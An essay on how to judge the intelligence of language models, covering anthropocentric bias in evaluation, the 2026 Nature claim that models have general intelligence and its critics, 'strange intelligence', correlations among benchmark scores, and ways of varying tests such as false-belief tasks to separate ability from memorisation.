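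In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction between performance and competence to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it had memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they rarely ask whether something incidental got in the way.

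### Incidental obstacles

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a system which fails a test must lack the ability. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives a whole sentence without asking it anything. Hu and Frank took pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one version of the test they asked the model which sentence was better English, and in the other they compared the two probabilities. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra skill, and young children also speak grammatically before they have it.

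Testing people and machines under different conditions can also cause low scores. An earlier study had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses inside clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples before the test questions, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more complicated than the people had faced. The students who lost to the chimpanzee Ayumu had a similar disadvantage, which researchers later removed by letting people practise.

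The amount of computing a model may do before it answers also matters. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can refine its internal state any number of times first. In one problem, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement, and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

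With enough ingenuity, someone could explain away any failure this way, as Macphail's defenders could with goldfish. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions. The obstacle must lower the score, and coping with it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Experimenters can check the first condition, but the second is harder to judge. For example, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without a tool. But applying a familiar relation to an unfamiliar order is arguably just what reasoning by analogy is. It would help to give the models a tool that only counts and see how much of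 the gap remains.

A lack of information can also look like a lack of intelligence. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter mentions findings that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to judges sometimes relying on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, and so out of the opinions used to train a model. Another participant replies that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant lawyer who had read only the opinions would probably make the same mistake.

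### Methods that people don't use

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model which gets the right answers by a method people don't use has no real competence. They argue, for example, that a model can add if it has a method that works for any sum, whether or not people use the same method.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small neural network had learned to add in a way few people do. They trained it on a kind of addition in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the sums it had seen, then developed a general method that represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines the rotations. This method also works for sums that weren't in the training data.

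Millière and Rathkopf cite the same network as an example of auxiliary oversight. For a while after the general method had formed, the memorised answers interfered with it, and the network still did badly on new sums. Anyone judging the network by its score at that stage would have concluded that it hadn't learned to add.

Millière and Rathkopf object to requiring a machine to be like humans. If we define an ability partly by what brains are made of, no computer can have it, and experiments become pointless. An obvious objection is that human thought is the proper yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of minds that use language, and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf do agree that we have to start by looking for abilities like our own.

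We can still have good reasons to distrust an unfamiliar method. A machine that looks up sums in a giant table would fail on any sum not in the table. But this objection is to the method's limited range, and it would apply equally to a person who had memorised the table.

### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in Nature that machines already have general intelligence, and that anthropocentric bias keeps people from seeing it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

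1. Humans have general intelligence, although no human knows everything or avoids mistakes.
2. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. By that standard, the best language models do at least as well as many people.
5. What they lack, such as bodies and goals of their own, is typical of humans but not necessary for general intelligence.
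6. So the best language models have general intelligence.

They assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposing view coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Their assumption is reasonable if general intelligence comes in degrees and doesn't require solving every problem.

Johnson says their evidence about the models comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in one Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They claim only that the models reach the lower two tiers, and point out that few people reach the highest.

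Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections, with replies from philosophers. They answer the objection that intelligence requires a body by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner replies that hardly any critic requires a *human* body, since many call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, the critics think that general intelligence requires responding adaptively to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking did that all his life, so he is a poor example of a mind without a body.

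Language models have been compared to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, to argue that intelligence doesn't require having goals of one's own. Conner thinks this is too quick because it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. The dispute is partly about whether intelligence includes deciding what to do or only being able to do it. A consultant who never chooses her own projects can be extremely intelligent, but she still has to choose many smaller goals to finish each one.

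Their answer to the objection that models need far more examples than children do to learn is weaker. It is that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if the two learn everything at those rates, in forty years one will master four subjects and the other forty. If general intelligence is the ability to learn many domains, speed of learning is part of it. A defender of the models could reply that they get through their examples much faster than a child could, so the comparison depends on whether we count examples or years.

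### Look-up tables and imitation fruit

Chen and colleagues start by defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects that a large enough look-up table could do any task that consists of typing replies to typed messages. Its makers would list every possible conversation in advance and store a suitable reply for each. The table would behave just like an intelligent person, but nobody would call it intelligent.

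No one could build such a table, because there are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system small enough to exist must therefore produce most of its replies in some other way, most obviously by finding patterns that apply to new cases.

Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the table still shows that intelligence can't simply be a matter of behaviour, and this defeats the definition. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good replies without being bigger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. They could accept his point about the definition and still argue that behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence in any system of practical size.

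Maudlin also argues that treating people and machines differently isn't biased. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we attribute it to others when we think they are doing something suitably similar. The fact that someone is human and isn't secretly using a phone is relevant evidence. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

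We can draw different conclusions from the same exam result for a person and a machine without being prejudiced against machines. Suppose that half of all candidates, whether people or machines, have the ability that an exam is meant to measure, and that 90 per cent of those who have it pass. Among those who lack it, 5 per cent of the people pass by luck, but 60 per cent of the machines pass because they met similar questions in training. The chance that a candidate who passes has the ability is then about 95 per cent for a person but only 60 per cent for a machine.

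But better tests can make up the difference. Suppose the machine passes another exam, with entirely new questions, which only 5 per cent of machines without the ability would pass. The chance that it has the ability then rises to about 96 per cent. Maudlin has given a good reason to test machines more strictly, but they could still eventually pass. He goes further than this, because when another commenter asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him on their own, he said no. He would be more willing to attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved, so he isn't using humans or even life on Earth as the standard.

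In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) also argues that people and machines are not comparable. We don't yet know how human minds produce their behaviour, but we built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour well enough without assuming that they are intelligent, and that only behaviour it could not fully explain would show intelligence.

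This condition is too strict. If neuroscientists fully explained how brains work, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci's description of the mechanism also leaves out most of what we want to know. Nanda's team knew that their network's training rewarded correct sums, but they had to look inside the network to discover the rotations.

### Embodiment and the changing definition

Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues change their standard partway through. They begin with an anthropocentric definition, based on the tasks that humans can do. But when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body or dealing with the physical world, Chen and colleagues call that demand anthropocentric. Story says a disembodied alien might well be intelligent, but by their definition it would not have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it couldn't do all of those tasks.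 *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, similarly criticizes them for slipping from general intelligence to AGI.

The authors could answer that the definition covers only *cognitive* tasks, and only "almost all" of those. They say that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. But steering a hand towards a cup that someone is moving takes a lot of information processing, and somebody has to decide whether that makes it cognitive. If it does, a system that can't do this or anything like it can't do a large part of the cognitive tasks.

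They would do better to give up the list. If general intelligence is the ability to learn many domains, a mind without a body could have it, and so could the alien on the radio. But they would then need different evidence. An olympiad medal shows that a model can solve hard mathematical problems, but it is only indirect evidence of how many new subjects the model could learn. Story's objection therefore shows that they can't use human tasks as the standard only when it suits their conclusion, but it leaves open whether current models have general intelligence.

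### Strange intelligence

In the same month, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questioned whether it makes sense to ask how close machines are to the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the "linear model", in which AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level and then becomes superintelligent. Schneider pointed out that chatbots don't fit anywhere in this sequence because they have a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities.

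Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar in its behaviour, in the processes that produce that behaviour, or both. The Turing test assesses only conversational behaviour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be stranger than an octopus, which at least has to find food and mates and navigate its surroundings, as we do.

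One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. A change to a photograph that is too slight for people to see can make a program that labels images get it badly wrong. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs never learned what the labels mean. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions. A drawing can make two equal lines look unequal to people, but we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence, even though the mistake might seem silly to a creature that saw the lines correctly.

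They conclude that a bizarre failure at one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success at one task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that the system has it.

AI's abilities seem strange partly because of the units we use. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that AI looks uneven, and we don't, because we have made ourselves the standard. In an hour, a person might do 60 sums and recognise 600 faces, while a machine might do 6 million sums and recognise 300 faces. If the person's results count as 1, the machine scores 100,000 for sums and 0.5 for faces, so it looks very uneven. If the machine's results count as 1 instead, the person looks uneven, scoring 0.00001 for sums and 2 for faces.

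Changing the units doesn't remove all the unevenness, however. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but the models did much worse with such details than without them. Newer models may cope better, but a system that solves a problem and then fails a version with the same solution is inconsistent whichever units are used.

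Mixed abilities don't by themselves rule out a single ranking, since a points table can rank decathletes with different strengths. But someone has to decide how many points each ability earns, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no points table for minds is clearly better than all its rivals. They add that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The strength of these correlations can be measured, at least among machines.

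### Correlations between test scores

AI models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, so a model that does well at mathematics tends to do well elsewhere. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. These figures are evidence against the view that a machine's abilities are unrelated.

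Even with a correlation of 0.73, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on two tests nearly one time in four, if scores follow a bell curve. This will mostly happen to models with similar scores, which are often the ones people want to compare.

Part of the correlation also comes from the models' dates, as Krakauer noted of his own sample. Consider four imaginary models.

| Model | Released | Test A | Test B |
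|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| R | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| S | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.95. But within each year, the model that scores higher on one test scores lower on the other. The high correlation shows only that the 2026 models are better than the 2023 models. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

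The number of factors that researchers find also varies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found one factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, while Burnell and colleagues found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to the choice of models and to sets of tests that are too small and too similar. Even when one factor dominates, it usually leaves some of the variation unexplained. Krakauer found a smaller second factor that separated school word problems and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the remaining pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*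 (2026) found that most exam subjects lie close to a common trait, but that mathematics and physics depart from it.

So a single ranking of current language models is a useful summary, and it loses less information than one might expect from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. But these correlations all come from systems that companies build in similar ways, from similar data, and test on similar things. If we added a few hundred pocket calculators and chess programs to the sample, skill at arithmetic or chess would no longer correlate with skill at everything else. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low on its overall index despite being very capable in their own field.

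Correlations among models also can't show where people belong in the ranking. A person may remember less than the weakest chatbot but be better than the strongest at finding her way around an unfamiliar house. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still applies here, because whether she ranks above or below the chatbots depends on the relative weight given to memory and navigation.

### Mistaking human-like output for human ability

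The opposite mistake is to attribute a human ability to a machine because its output looks human. A recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In 2025 they reported that it could predict human behaviour with up to 64 per cent accuracy, and took this as evidence that it had captured how people make decisions. But a model can predict people's choices without making decisions the way they do. According to Live Science, a later study suggested instead that Centaur was just very good at memorising patterns.

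A machine can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The Yale Review describes a program that was very accurate at telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did extremely well on programming problems published before then and much worse on later ones, probably because the earlier problems were in its training data.

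*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in reply to the Nature article, gives further examples. Some medical models remained accurate even when key inputs were missing. In another study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but tended to give confident verdicts where people held back because the evidence was mixed. Marcus and his co-authors say that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so it is no evidence of whether those processes support good judgement. That is too strong, since behaviour in a wider range of cases revealed the difference. And a process that differs from ours could still be a good one. The models' overconfidence is a defect because it leads to mistakes, and it would be just as much a defect in a person.

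Tests designed for people are especially likely to mislead, because they assume, for instance, that the test-taker hasn't memorised much of the internet. They can also hide an ability by testing it in a form that suits only people. We can often find out which mistake we risk making by varying the test.

| Change to the test | If the system has the ability | If it lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
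| Remove an incidental obstacle, such as an awkward answer format | A low score should rise | A low score should stay low |
| Remove information that the answer depends on, such as the scan | A high score should fall | A high score may survive |
| Change something irrelevant, such as the ruler | The answers should stay the same | The answers may change |
| Change something that alters the correct answer | The answers should change with it | The old answers may persist |

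One example is the false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and goes out. While she is out, Ben moves it to a cupboard. The child is asked where Anna will look when she comes back, and the correct answer is the drawer.

Suppose a language model fails because it doesn't answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different ways of finishing the story. If it gives "drawer" a much higher probability than "cupboard", and does the same for many similar stories, it would be a mistake to conclude from the failure that it can't keep track of beliefs.

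If the model gives the right answer, "drawer", it could have learned it from the wording alone, because the story is so well known. To test this, the experimenter can add that Ben phoned Anna to tell her about the cupboard. A system that keeps track of what Anna believes should now answer "cupboard", but one that has only learned the usual story may still answer "drawer".

Neither change alone settles the matter, because a model could have seen the version with the phone call before too, or something else in it could have confused the model. Experimenters need many stories, including new ones, and they should give people and models the same stories, instructions and practice. Otherwise they may expect near-perfect answers from a machine while excusing people's mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against this error, called anthropofabulation, in tests of grammar.
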